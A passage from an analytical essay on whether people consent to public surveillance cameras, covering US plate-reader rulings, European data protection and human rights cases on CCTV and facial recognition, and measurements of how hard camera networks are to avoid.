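Judge Sara Hill excluded the drugs from evidence. She accepted that the cameras record less detail than a phone, but thought they came close to the dragnet the Supreme Court had warned about in *Knotts*. The tool collects information on every car that passes any connected camera and "serves it up" to officers on demand. She answered the argument that roads are public by saying that phones also move through places where people can see their owners. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor whom Smalley interviewed, called Hill's decision the first ruling that some plate-reader searches require a warrant.

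Hill relied on *Chatrie* but did not follow all of it. She objected to the police cataloguing people's whereabouts "over an extended period of time", which suggests that a search covering one afternoon might be lawful. Kagan had refused to draw a line based on duration. Hill could not simply adopt the two-hour holding, because it rested partly on people carrying phones indoors.

The Alabama defendant asked for the same result a few weeks later, and Judge Bill Lewis refused. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Lewis found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and relied on *Knotts*. Hill had worried that the network might grow until it resembled a fleet of drones over a city. Lewis replied that judges must decide on the facts before them, not on what Flock might do in future. He also denied that the database was round-the-clock surveillance, because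 "a person must actively pass by one of the cameras" for it to collect anything.

That remark is the nearest any of the three judges came to the stay-away defence. If Lewis meant that the record is patchy because the cameras are fixed, he was making Davis's point, which is reasonable. If he meant that drivers bring the recording on themselves by driving past, the argument is weak. Passing a camera on the way to work is an act, but so was turning on Location History, and the U.S. Supreme Court had just held that Chatrie did not surrender his privacy by doing that. Google at least showed Chatrie a prompt on his screen, so a driver has usually done less than he had to invite the recording.

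### Whether there is a middle position

Orin Kerr, a law professor who filed a brief in *Chatrie*, thinks only two rules for plate readers are coherent. Either every police query of the database is a search, or no query is a search as long as the records cover only public roads. This view fits his long-standing criticism of the mosaic theory. In a 2012 article, he warned that judges would struggle to say how long the police could watch someone before lawful observation became a search.

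*Chatrie* strengthens this case. If the amount of data does not matter, fifty sightings are a search only if one sighting is. If one is, a detective who wants to know whether a car was near a hit-and-run at nine o'clock would need a warrant, just as the Oklahoma deputy did. Those who find that absurd can go back to *Knotts* and say that nobody has privacy on the road, in which case fifty sightings are not a search either. This is Persson and Savulescu's principle about duration in legal form, and it would make Ruth's list lawful if she had driven everywhere. Hill's position lies between the two, and she would need to say how long an extended period is.

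In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, Tokson (2026), also a law professor, reads the same material differently and argues that recent federal and state decisions indicate that plate-reader cameras are unconstitutional. Robert Frommer, one of the Norfolk drivers' lawyers, told Smalley that he expected the Oklahoma ruling to be the first of many. The rulings so far support this view less than Tokson's title suggests. The day after Hill ruled, a Californian judge dismissed a state constitutional challenge to San Jose's network, an outcome Reason called much more typical. The Alabama ruling came about two weeks after Tokson's article. However, most of the decisions in favour of the police came before *Chatrie*, which made it harder for judges to argue that a few sightings were too little to count.

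Kerr's choice between two rules also leaves out a third. Kagan dismissed the two-hour limit because the police were drawing on an all-encompassing database, so a court could examine the database and ignore the length of the query. Any search of a network dense enough to follow most people through most of their day would then need a warrant, and searches of sparser networks would not. Davis did something like this when he asked what Norfolk's cameras were capable of revealing. He said the answer might change if a city put cameras on one street corner after another, because it might end up with the equivalent of the tracker in *Jones*. This rule is still vague, because nobody has said how dense a network must be, but a court could apply it using a map of the network.

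A court would also have to decide which cameras to count. Davis looked only at Norfolk's, and the Virginia law now keeps the data within the state, but the Oklahoma deputy searched a national network. In May 2025, according to Sanders, officers in Texas searched 83,000 cameras across the country, including some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said they feared for her safety. If courts count each city's cameras separately, almost no network will be dense enough, however much the police can see by searching them together.

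A rule based on density would strengthen Fourth Amendment protection as a network became harder to avoid. But it would offer no protection while the network was still growing, when a city could most easily decide not to build it. The Fourth Circuit may be the first appeals court to choose among these positions after *Chatrie*. It ruled against Baltimore's surveillance planes in 2021, and when its full bench heard *Chatrie* in 2025, the judges split seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

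## What data protection and human rights law asks of public cameras

In the American cases, the police usually win once a judge decides that the driver had no privacy on the road. European law requires anyone who systematically records identifiable people to justify it, even if any passer-by could have seen the same thing. The justification is rarely that those people agreed to be recorded.

František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, fixed a camera under the roof of his house after someone attacked his family and broke their windows. The camera covered the entrance, the footpath and the house opposite. It recorded two suspects, and one of them complained about the filming. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a camera covering even part of a public space is not a purely household activity. Ryneš therefore had to follow data protection law, although the court accepted that protecting his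 family could justify the filming. Ryberg's Mrs Aremac may watch the street from her armchair for as long as she likes, but she would have legal duties to passers-by if she left a recording camera in the window.

### Why consent is seldom the legal basis

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and Britain kept a close copy when it left the EU. An operator may use personal data if it has any one of six legal bases. The person may have consented, or the operator may need the data to carry out a contract, meet a legal obligation, protect somebody's life, or perform a public task laid down in law. The operator may also have a legitimate interest, such as preventing theft, that the person's own interests do not outweigh. Consent has no priority over the other bases.

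Consent is also the hardest legal basis to establish for a camera. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and shown by a statement or a clear affirmative act. *Smart Cities* notes that silence and inactivity do not count. Simmons's board members, who agreed to a new meeting date by saying nothing, would not have consented under the GDPR. This requirement excludes most tacit consent, whether or not the person had an alternative.

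Consent must be "freely given", and according to the regulation's preamble it is not if the person has no genuine choice, or cannot refuse or withdraw without detriment. This is close to Olsaretti's test, though the preamble doesn't specify how much detriment is too much. It also warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the two sides, particularly where the operator is a public authority. A resident may need the same council for housing, a school place and a parking permit, and she can't switch to another council. She might agree to something because she fears that refusing would harm her other dealings with it. A council can still get valid consent for things people can refuse without losing anything, such as an email list about roadworks.

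People must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. If walking into view of a camera were consent, walking out ought to withdraw it, and the operator would then have to delete the footage unless another legal basis applied. No operator works like this, which suggests that none believes the footage depends on consent.

### People who walk into view

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed the stay-away defence almost directly in its *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices*, finalised in January 2020. Under the guidelines, consent can justify systematic monitoring only in exceptional cases. A camera films an unknown number of people at once, so the operator can hardly prove that each of them agreed beforehand. Walking into a marked area, even through a special gate or corridor,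 is not in itself the affirmative act that consent requires. In the board's example, consent could work for an athlete who asks to be filmed during training, but it is doubtful if the club films the whole team, because a player may agree only to avoid letting the others down. A commentary on Mondaq describes it as "impossible to believe" that operators would collect consent from everyone in a large area.

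An operator relying on a legitimate interest has to consider what people could reasonably expect. The EDPB considers signs irrelevant to what people can objectively expect, so a shopkeeper cannot argue that customers expected filming because a sign told them about it. This avoids the circularity that troubled Tunick and Nissenbaum, since an operator cannot lower people's expectations of privacy by putting up a notice.

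Signs are still compulsory. They have to tell people who is filming and why, and people should be able to read them before they enter the monitored area. They should also let people work out roughly what the camera covers, so that they can avoid it or change what they do. European regulators therefore think it worthwhile to help people avoid cameras, but they do not infer that those who carry on walking have agreed. (Whether people read the signs is a separate question.)

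Instead of getting consent, an operator has to show that it needs the camera. The EDPB's consultation draft, *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2019), gives examples. "For your safety" is too vague a purpose. A shop owner who fears vandalism needs evidence about the neighbourhood, not just national crime statistics, and should first consider better lighting, locks or fences. A bookshop protecting its own windows should not normally film the pavement. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when carrying out their tasks, so a council usually has to rely on a public task with a basis in law.

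These tests are harder for the operator to meet than the stay-away defence, but the operator is the first to apply them. A council decides for itself that its cameras are necessary, and a regulator might not review the decision until somebody complains.

South Korea reaches a similar result more directly. According to an article in *Smart Cities*, its privacy statute exempts cameras in public space from the consent requirement for certain public duties if the operator posts signs. Since September 2023, the statute has applied an opt-out rule to filming with mobile cameras. The article calls implied consent "at best, a legal fiction", and Korean law at least does not rely on it for fixed cameras.

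### Why the right to object is hard to use

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, people who never consented can still object, on grounds relating to their own situation, to data use that rests on a public task or a legitimate interest. The operator then has to stop using that person's data unless it has compelling grounds that override their interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. On paper, this right is stronger than any an American driver has against a plate reader, because the operator has to justify itself to the individual who objects.

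The right to object works well for a mailing list, since the company can delete one name. Suppose Ruth objects to the council camera opposite her clinic. To leave her out of the footage, or to delete her from it later, the council would have to recognise her, so it would have to store her face and compare everyone in the street with it. This would be worse for her and for everyone else than ordinary filming. She would also have to tell the council who she is and why the camera bothers her, when she wanted nobody there to know about the clinic.

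The EDPB accepted that people may object before, during or after their time in view. It concluded that, unless the operator has compelling grounds, it may monitor an area where people are identifiable only if it can stop the camera immediately on request, or if it restricts the area so tightly that it can get everyone's approval before they enter. The restricted area must also not be one that people are entitled to enter as citizens. That excludes streets, for much the same reason that a council cannot make being filmed a condition of using the high street.

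Taken literally, this means that the operator of a street camera needs either compelling grounds or someone ready to switch it off. In practice, operators claim compelling grounds. In one example from the guidelines, a company that films its entrance after security breaches may refuse a visitor's objection because it needs the stored footage for an investigation.

Ruth would do better to object afterwards, giving the day and time of her visit so that somebody could find the footage. But the council normally has a month to reply, and the regulators think most footage should be deleted within a few days. By the time she got an answer, the footage might already be gone, and the camera would have filmed her next four visits.

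Her legal position would be even weaker against the police. The GDPR does not cover police work on crime, which falls under a separate EU directive. The directive lets people ask for access to their data and, in some cases, for its deletion, but it contains no general right to object. According to its preamble, consent alone cannot justify data use when the police order somebody to comply, because the person has no genuine choice. Britain has similar rules. So when the British Transport Police call taking part in facial recognition voluntary, they mean that they offer another route. Their legal case for scanning people who don't take it has to rest on policing needs.

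### Peck and Glukhin

Public bodies must also meet a test under human rights law. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A government may interfere with it only if doing so is in accordance with the law and necessary in a democratic society for a purpose such as preventing crime. The European Court of Human Rights has applied Article 8 to people in the street.

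One evening in August 1995, a camera operator working for Brentwood council in Essex saw Geoffrey Peck on the high street with a kitchen knife and called the police. Peck had just tried to kill himself, although the footage did not show the attempt. Officers took the knife and got him medical help, and he never complained about that. But the council gave pictures and footage to newspapers and television programmes to publicise its cameras, and people who knew Peck recognised him.

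In *Peck v. United Kingdom* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights held that a council had violated Peck's right to private life by releasing CCTV footage of him in a public street. The government argued that his actions had already been public. The court replied that he was not there to take part in a public event and was not a public figure, and that far more people had seen him than he could have foreseen. It also pointed out that the council could have asked for his consent or hidden his face properly.

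The ruling fits Nissenbaum's theory closely, because the wrong was moving the footage from a control room to the evening news. It is less help to someone who objects to being filmed at all, because the judges repeated that watching a public place through a camera does not in itself interfere with private life. Recording the images, and keeping them systematically or permanently, may do so.

*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) concerned how footage is used after it is recorded. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of the journey on a public Telegram channel, identified him and collected footage from the stations he had used. A week later they arrested him in the underground. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for demonstrating without notifying the authorities. Glukhin said police had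 used facial recognition to identify and find him. Russia neither admitted nor denied this, and the European Court of Human Rights inferred from the circumstances that he was right.

The Strasbourg judges found violations of Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. They held that facial recognition requires a very high level of justification, and live facial recognition the highest. They found no such justification because his offence was minor and his protest peaceful. It made no difference that he had wanted an audience. The ruling gives some legal protection to the people Stahl worries about, those who speak in public, although the court relied on the effect on individual protesters, not on harm to public debate.

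The ruling came after Russia had left the Convention, so Muscovites gained little from it. But judges in other member states still look to it when they interpret Article 8.

### Cardiff

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought Britain's first major case on live facial recognition. He said that South Wales Police had scanned him in Cardiff in December 2017 and again the next March, at a protest outside a defence exhibition. On the first occasion, he said, he saw no signs and could not read the words on the side of the police van until he was within a few feet of it.

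Both courts agreed that scanning him interfered with his private life, even though the system would have deleted his data almost at once. Neither treated his presence in a shopping street as permission. An ordinary police photograph of someone in the street would not have counted as interference. Holgate and Farbey, the judges in the later London case, explain that the difference is the biometric signature, which is unique to each person.

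In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* that the force had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also failed to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. A force could fix these faults with better paperwork and testing, and other forces began to do so.

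Bridges lost on the question of balance. The Court of Appeal thought the effect on him was negligible, as it would be for any passer-by who was not on the watchlist. His lawyers replied that the police had scanned a great many passers-by, but the judges said that a negligible effect did not become weightier because others had experienced it too, and that the balance was a matter of judgement rather than multiplication.

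This part of the ruling conflicts with Véliz's comparison between lost privacy and litter. If people share the loss, as with anonymity in a crowd, a court that examines one person at a time will find no loss in each case and never consider the total. The London police's own policy is more protective than the ruling, because under it a deployment is less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects.

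### London

The High Court challenge to that policy failed on 21 April 2026. In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge had matched one claimant, the volunteer youth worker Shaun Thompson, with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The other claimant, Big Brother Watch director Silkie Carlo, had followed the advice in the stay-away defence. She skipped a demonstration at the King's coronation because the police had announced they would use facial recognition, and she avoids the Notting Hill Carnival for the same reason.

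The police accepted that Carlo, like Thompson, could bring a claim as a victim under the Convention. This was a concession and not a ruling, but it suggests that in human rights law, giving up a protest to avoid the cameras can be part of the harm a claimant complains about, whereas the defence treats it as the remedy.

Thompson and Carlo argued only that the policy left officers too much choice about where, why and against whom they used the cameras, and did not ask the court to decide whether the scanning was necessary or proportionate. Holgate and Farbey held that the policy's rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The policy lets the police use the cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and infrastructure, or where they have specific intelligence about a wanted person. A senior officer must approve each deployment as proportionate.

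The judges also found that the policy lets people foresee, to a reasonable degree, the consequences of travelling through an area where the police are scanning. People need to be able to foresee how officials will use a power so that officials can't use it on a whim. This requirement resembles the stay-away defence but has a different purpose. Nobody suggested that Londoners who could foresee the scanning had agreed to it.

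The claimants tried to show how hard the cameras could become to avoid. Martin Utley, a professor at University College London, first estimated that the policy allowed cameras in 85 per cent of the police district. The police replied that he had included back gardens and the River Thames, and put the figure at 7.6 per cent. Utley then counted only roads and paths and arrived at 62 per cent. Part of the gap arises because the police gave the usable ground as a share of all London, most of which nobody can walk on. All three figures measure where the police might put a camera, not how many streets have one.

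The court refused to admit Utley's reports. It said there is no inherent link between how much of a city a policy covers and whether the policy is lawful, because a policy could cover a large area under clear rules or a small one arbitrarily. That correctly answers the question the claimants asked, but it means the premise about avoidance, on which the opt-out argument depends, had no bearing on the result. The premise might have mattered if the claimants had challenged proportionality, because the court would then have had to weigh how much the scanning burdens people.

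Carlo also said she had seen officers stop people for covering their faces near the cameras, and that one officer admitted covering up was legal but called it suspicious. The court excluded this evidence because it concerned practice rather than the policy. If her account is right, avoiding the cameras can attract more police attention than walking past them.

Page's *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (2026) lists questions that the narrow claim left undecided, including whether the scanning is necessary, whether it discriminates, and whether the policy suits permanent cameras. The claimants' lawyers had argued that a permanent network would make it "impossible" to move around London without giving up biometric data, according to The Independent's *Pair lose High Court challenge against Metropolitan Police* (2026). The judges declined to consider questions about permanent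 systems, calling them speculation. Six months later, Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reported that the force would put permanent facial recognition cameras on Oxford Street in December. The planned appeal might let a higher court consider such systems.

### The EU's ban and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act approaches the matter from the other end, by prohibiting the practice and then listing exceptions. Since 2 February 2025, police in the EU may not use real-time facial recognition in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

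- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, a national law must permit the use. A judge or an independent authority has to approve each use in advance, although in an emergency the police may start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. The police also have to limit the time, the area and the people they are looking for.

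London's hotspot deployments would not meet these rules. The Metropolitan Police may include people wanted for theft or drug offences on their watchlists, which held about 15,500 names on average between September 2024 and May 2025. In that time, 130 deployments scanned about 1.7 million faces, according to evidence presented to Holgate and Farbey. The AI Act does not bind the British police, and Britain has no equivalent statute.

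Consent is not among the exceptions to the ban, so a police force could not escape it by putting up signs and scanning only those who walked on. The Act defines remote identification partly by people's lack of active involvement. The definition therefore covers a passenger crossing a station concourse but not a traveller who steps up to a passport gate and presents her face. The stay-away defence blurs this distinction between doing something in order to have one's face checked and merely being there when it happens.

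The ban has large gaps. It covers only law enforcement, so a supermarket's cameras remain subject to the GDPR. It also covers only live scanning, so if the police record a square and search the footage for faces the next day, the Act instead regulates the system as high-risk, under rules that take effect later. This second gap matters more for Ruth, whose list came from stored footage.

In the EU, the GDPR generally prohibits shops and cities from using biometric data to identify people. The few exceptions include explicit consent. Another exception covers data that people have plainly made public themselves, but the EDPB says that coming within range of a camera does not show that someone intends to make their data public. *Smart Cities* concludes that the rule is close to a ban because a city cannot get explicit consent from every passer-by. The rule is not a complete ban, since national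 laws can add exceptions for substantial public interests.

### Where the law demands consent

Some laws generally require consent to use people's face or fingerprint data. These laws are a good test of the defence that people consent by entering past a sign, because they would be easy to satisfy if that were true.

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 has the clearest consent rule. A company may not collect a fingerprint or a scan of someone's face geometry until it has told them in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and has received a written release. Walking past a notice in a shop does not count as a release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In 2019 the state's highest court held that they need not prove any harm beyond the violation itself, in a case about a theme park that took a boy's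 thumbprint for a season pass.

But the Illinois law does more to require a signature than to ensure a free choice. An employer can make signing the release a condition of the job, which European regulators would regard with suspicion. The law also exempts state and local government, so it does not restrict police cameras in Chicago. Since 2021, New York City has required shops, restaurants and entertainment venues that collect customers' biometric data to post a clear sign at the entrance, but not to get consent. These businesses must inform people, as they must in Europe, but they do not have to show that the collection is necessary.

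In 2020, Canadian regulators considered whether a sign at the door gave people enough notice of cameras. Cadillac Fairview, a property company, had put small cameras inside the digital directories at 12 shopping malls, and software estimated the age and gender of people who looked at the maps. The practice became public in 2018, after a visitor to a Calgary mall noticed that one of the screens showed a program window with a name that suggested what the software did. The company said it was not identifying anyone and that stickers on the mall doors referred shoppers to its privacy policy. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia privacy commissioners found that a contractor had kept about five million numerical representations of faces.

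The commissioners ruled that the stickers did not produce meaningful consent. A shopper using the map to find a shoe shop had no reason to expect a camera in it. An employee at a guest services desk was confused when investigators asked for the privacy policy. The company had already stopped using the software, but it refused to promise to get express consent if it started again.

An Australian case from 2021 is a better test than the stickers of whether a sign can secure consent, because its sign was very direct. The convenience chain 7-Eleven had put tablets in about 700 stores to collect customer feedback, and the tablets photographed the faces of people who used them. Notices told customers that by entering they consented to facial recognition cameras capturing and storing their images. The Australian information commissioner still found no consent. A customer who walks in to buy milk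 has not unambiguously agreed to anything, and the notice neither explained how the company would use the images nor connected them with the survey. Raz's park visitors, who read the rules and went in to enjoy the park, were in much the same position.

Between 2018 and 2021, the Australian hardware chain Bunnings used cameras to compare the faces of people entering more than 60 stores with a list of people it associated with theft, violence or other misconduct. Australia's privacy commissioner found in 2024 that the company had collected sensitive information without consent and without properly telling customers. Bunnings argued mainly that exceptions to the consent rule applied, not that its customers had agreed.

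In February 2026, the Administrative Review Tribunal largely accepted that argument. Taking into account how quickly the system deleted faces that matched nobody, it held that Bunnings could use the technology without consent for the limited purpose of tackling serious crime and protecting staff and customers from violence. But it upheld the findings that Bunnings had not told customers enough. The sign did not count as consent and was inadequate even as a notice.

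The reasoning moves Australia closer to Europe, since the operator now has to argue that collection is necessary rather than that shoppers accepted it. It also shows how a consent rule can be set aside where it would matter most. One Australian exception allows collection without consent to prevent a serious threat to life, health or safety if getting consent is unreasonable or impracticable. A shop can easily ask one customer for consent to take a fingerprint, but asking everyone it scans on the way in is nearly impossible, so operators of larger systems can more easily meet that part of the test.

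## Measurements: whether camera networks can be avoided

The opt-out argument holds that people can refuse a camera network only by leaving public space, so it depends on whether they can avoid the cameras without leaving. The judges in London and Norfolk decided their cases without considering that question. Most streets have no camera that feeds a network, so the argument's claim is literally false almost everywhere. But to go unrecorded, people have to know which streets those are and be able to use them for every trip. The measurements suggest that few drivers can do both in a city with many plate readers.

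### Counting cameras

Few cities publish a full list of their cameras, so researchers count them in photographs. Sheng, Yao and Goel (2021), in *Surveilling Surveillance*, chose 100,000 random points on the roads of each of 16 large cities and took a Google Street View image of one side of the street at each point. Software marked anything that looked like a camera, and people checked every mark. In New York they confirmed 556 cameras. The images covered about 9 per cent of the city's roadsides, and the software found only 63 per cent of the cameras in test images, so the estimated total was about 556 ÷ 0.09 ÷ 0.63, or roughly 10,000.

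This method gave estimates of 0.95 cameras per kilometre of road in Seoul, 0.76 in Paris, 0.62 in New York, 0.45 in London and 0.16 in Los Angeles. At the London rate, someone who walked a kilometre would usually pass no camera. But cameras cluster where people go. In the American cities, images from mixed-use districts were more than three times as likely to show a camera as those from residential ones. The estimates are also too low, because the method misses indoor cameras and most doorbell cameras. A coding error also made the researchers use the oldest suitable image at each point instead of the newest.

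Amnesty International recruited thousands of volunteers to look for cameras at New York's junctions. They found more than 25,500, according to *Inside the NYPD's Surveillance Machine*. That is two and a half times the estimate by Sheng and colleagues for all the city's roads, though older images probably explain part of the difference. About 87 per cent of the cameras were on buildings, according to *Decode Surveillance NYC Methodology* (2022). Only 2,266 were dome cameras on poles, the kind most likely to belong to the police or the transport department.

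A New Yorker on foot can hardly avoid cameras, but most of those cameras probably belong to private owners. Near the corner of Grand Street and Eldridge Street in Manhattan, Amnesty International's *Surveillance city* counted seven public cameras and more than 170 private ones. Its modelling suggested that they could track faces from up to 200 metres away. A shop's camera becomes part of a network only if somebody can search its footage along with other people's. Police can come close to this by collecting footage after a crime.

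Plate readers are much more clearly a network, because one company makes most of them and lets its customers share data. Jennings (2026), in *Where Flock cameras and other license plate readers are watching*, used a public map to put the American total at about 140,000. More than 4,000 were in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, while most counties had fewer than 50 and many had none listed. The totals are uncertain, because Flock and its competitors do not publish locations, so volunteers have to find the cameras. SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026) reports that two volunteer maps listed about 132,000 and 134,000 in August, and that both are probably incomplete. Seets (2026), in *What We Know*, counts more than 100,000 from Flock alone.

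A driver in a county without cameras can therefore avoid the network by staying there, but going to another town or state may not help. Sanders reports that when Texas officers looked for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion, they searched 83,000 cameras, including some in Washington and Illinois. That is more than half the number on the public map a year later. The search would return only the places where a camera had recorded her car, so its size doesn't mean the police knew where she was. But to stay out of the results, she would have had to avoid cameras across the country.

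### What the cameras recorded in Norfolk

The best evidence about individual drivers comes from the lawsuit that Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington brought against Norfolk. The city's cameras photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times between mid-February and early July 2025. The *Opinion and Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia puts the average at two or three sightings a day. (Schmidt's total works out at about three and a half, but the city said the counts included duplicates taken seconds apart.)

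Arrington lives in neighbouring Portsmouth and works as a home healthcare aide, often driving clients to appointments in Norfolk. The total for her car rises to at least 849, or about six a day, when it includes every Flock camera in the Hampton Roads region, which covers both cities. These regional figures come from the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), which the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns for civil liberties, filed for the two drivers.

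Both cars were among the 5 per cent that the city's cameras read most often, but many of the other vehicles may only have passed through. The police department's page on Flock's website, *Norfolk VA PD*, gives a count of 886,140 vehicles detected in 30 days. If the percentage refers to a similar total, the top 5 per cent is about 44,000 cars, and a Norfolk resident who drives to work could easily own one of them.

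The drivers' lawyers also hired a professor of applied mathematics, who used government data and commercial routing software to generate 15,000 realistic trips through Norfolk. The cameras caught 78.7 per cent of them at least once. He left out 43 cameras belonging to other organisations that share their data with the police, so the true figure is probably higher.

However, he assumed that people mostly take the fastest route, so the result shows how often cameras catch drivers who make no effort to avoid them, not how many could have found another way. In his own evidence, Schmidt said that avoiding the cameras, four of which are on the main road just outside his neighbourhood, would be "inconvenient" and would add time to virtually every trip, but he did not say that it was impossible.

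The police chose sites that were hard to drive around, and they also raised the number of cameras from a planned 20 to 172, partly because 20 would not give the coverage they wanted. Their chief told the council that drivers could hardly go "any distance without running into a camera". The city then refused to publish the locations, so residents who wanted to avoid the cameras had to look for them on their own.

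### The odds of an unrecorded trip

Cameras can be hard to avoid even when few junctions have them. Suppose that a city puts plate readers at 5 per cent of its junctions, chosen at random, and that a typical trip crosses 20 junctions. The chance that a trip goes unrecorded is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. Ten different trips cross 200 junctions, and the chance that none of them is recorded is about one in 28,500.

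| Junctions with a camera | Chance that one trip goes unrecorded | Chance that ten different trips all do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 13% |
| 2% | 67% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 12% | Less than one in a billion |

The model is wrong in several ways, and the errors do not all favour the same side.

Cities do not place cameras at random. Norfolk put many of its cameras at busy junctions and near motorway ramps, and the simulated trips there suggest that these sites catch as many trips as a much larger number of random ones would. In the random model, catching 78.7 per cent of trips that cross 20 junctions requires cameras at about 7.4 per cent of junctions. Norfolk's 75 camera sites would meet that share only if the city had about 1,000 junctions. With roughly 1,700 miles of road, it almost certainly has several times that many.

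*Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026) tests language models on investigations in a simulated version of Allentown, Pennsylvania. It puts 22 of its 74 plate readers on roads into the city. On other roads, excluding freeways and residential streets, its algorithm repeatedly picks the stretch used by the most drivers who have not yet passed a camera. A city that followed this rule would record as many additional people as possible with each new camera.

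The model also treats ten trips as ten separate chances of being recorded, which is wrong for people who drive the same route every day. The cameras on a commute are the same each day, so a driver's chance of going unrecorded on that route stays at 36 per cent however often she drives it. If there is one camera in each direction, the police get 480 records of her in a working year of 240 days, although with a 30-day storage limit the database would hold only about 40 of them at any time. Drivers who make only one regular trip are therefore more likely to go unrecorded than the table implies. But most people also drive to shops, schools and relatives, and four different regular trips cut the chance of going unrecorded to under 2 per cent.

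Finally, drivers can change their route if they know where the cameras are. With a good volunteer map and a grid of back streets, a driver might avoid nearly every fixed camera. Suppose this adds six minutes to each trip to and from work. Over 240 working days, that is 48 hours a year, more than a full working week, but many people would not call it a serious loss because it comes six minutes at a time. By Colburn's test, a driver who can spare the time probably has an acceptable alternative.

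Her map may also miss some cameras, because the police may add new ones and some plate readers are in patrol cars, which a map of fixed cameras can't track. Andrew Wheeler, a crime analyst who worked as an expert witness for the Norfolk drivers, recalls in *License Plate Reader Searches Should Require a Warrant* (2026) that the first plate readers he used, in Troy, New York, were inside police cars. Avoiding the cameras also requires another route, and Arrington has only a handful of bridges and tunnels to choose from when she crosses the Elizabeth River from Portsmouth to Norfolk.

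Detours will probably get harder to find. Wheeler, who likes the cameras but wants police to get a warrant before searching old records, says each one costs well under $3,000 and expects cities to eventually have them at every junction. Flock's chief executive has said he wants one on every street corner. If that happened, the premise that people can refuse only by staying off the roads would be true for drivers.

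### What a few sightings reveal

Avoiding most cameras may not help a driver much, because a few sightings can distinguish one person from everyone else. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of phone location records for 1.5 million people, with each point accurate only to the hour and the nearest phone mast. Four points were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people.

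Suppose 4,000 cars cross a town's bridge between seven and eight on Monday morning. Perhaps 100 of them pass the supermarket on Tuesday evening, three of those pass the primary school on Wednesday, and only one of those three is near the garden centre on Saturday afternoon. Four ordinary sightings can therefore be enough to single out one car.

Later studies found that larger crowds and coarser data do not make people much harder to single out. In 2021 Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye estimated that four points would still single out 93 per cent of people in a dataset of 60 million. In 2019 Gao, Sun and Cai tested plate-reader data from Guangzhou and found that five records singled out about 90 per cent of vehicles, even when they rounded the times to half a day.

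Singling out a record does not identify its owner unless somebody already knows four or five of the person's movements, as an employer or a former partner might. The police do not need this method for plate readers, since they can look up the plate. The findings matter more for operators who call their data anonymous, such as the company behind New York's Wi-Fi kiosks. Replacing each plate with a scrambled code does not prevent identification, because the same code appears at every sensor the car passes.

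Engineers can reduce the risk by keeping less data. *A City-Scale Dataset of Traffic Flows, Travel Times, and Urban Context* (2026) describes storing scrambled licence plates for a limited period, such as a day, using them to work out how traffic flowed between sensors, and then deleting them. The published data contain only totals. The sensors were also so far apart that they could miss substantial parts of a vehicle's path.

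That limit applies to police cameras too. On days when Norfolk's cameras recorded Schmidt or Arrington more than once, the sightings were on average 45 to 50 minutes and two and a half to three and a half miles apart. A driver could visit a doctor in that time without the cameras showing it. But the mathematics professor estimated a 99.4 per cent chance that the police could at least partly reconstruct one or more of the typical Norfolk driver's regular trips.

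### Going without the car, the phone or a visible face

A person who cannot avoid the cameras by driving differently may try to give them less to record. Most ways of doing this are legal, but each affects only one kind of sensor.

People can avoid plate readers by walking or cycling. This is practical in Manhattan, although the cameras that Amnesty's volunteers counted will still film them. It is much less practical in Norfolk, where the average distance between two sightings of Schmidt's car would take over an hour to walk. Norfolk's police also plan to install 65 live video cameras in roughly the same places as the plate readers.

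Leaving the phone at home is legal, but a parent without one can't take a call from the school, a courier can't get jobs, and many people can't show a ticket or log in at work. The U.S. Supreme Court had such difficulties in mind when it called phones indispensable to modern life.

Covering the face can defeat facial recognition, but it is not legal everywhere. France has enforced a ban on face coverings in public since April 2011, with fines of up to €150. In England people may usually cover their faces, but a senior police officer can designate an area where officers may order them to uncover. Nassau County, near New York City, made it a crime in 2024 to hide one's identity in public, with exceptions for health and religion. Even where covering is legal, it may attract attention, as Silkie Carlo said it did near the London cameras.

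Laws against covering a licence plate also affect people who are not trying to hide. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *ShotSpotter and the Misfires of Gunshot Detection Technology* reports that New York police have stopped a growing number of drivers for obstructed plates as the city has come to rely on traffic cameras. The increase was greatest in precincts with the most Black, Indigenous and other non-white residents, and the racial gap doubled between 2016 and 2021. A driver in one of these precincts may therefore be stopped for what looks like avoidance when the plate is only dirty.

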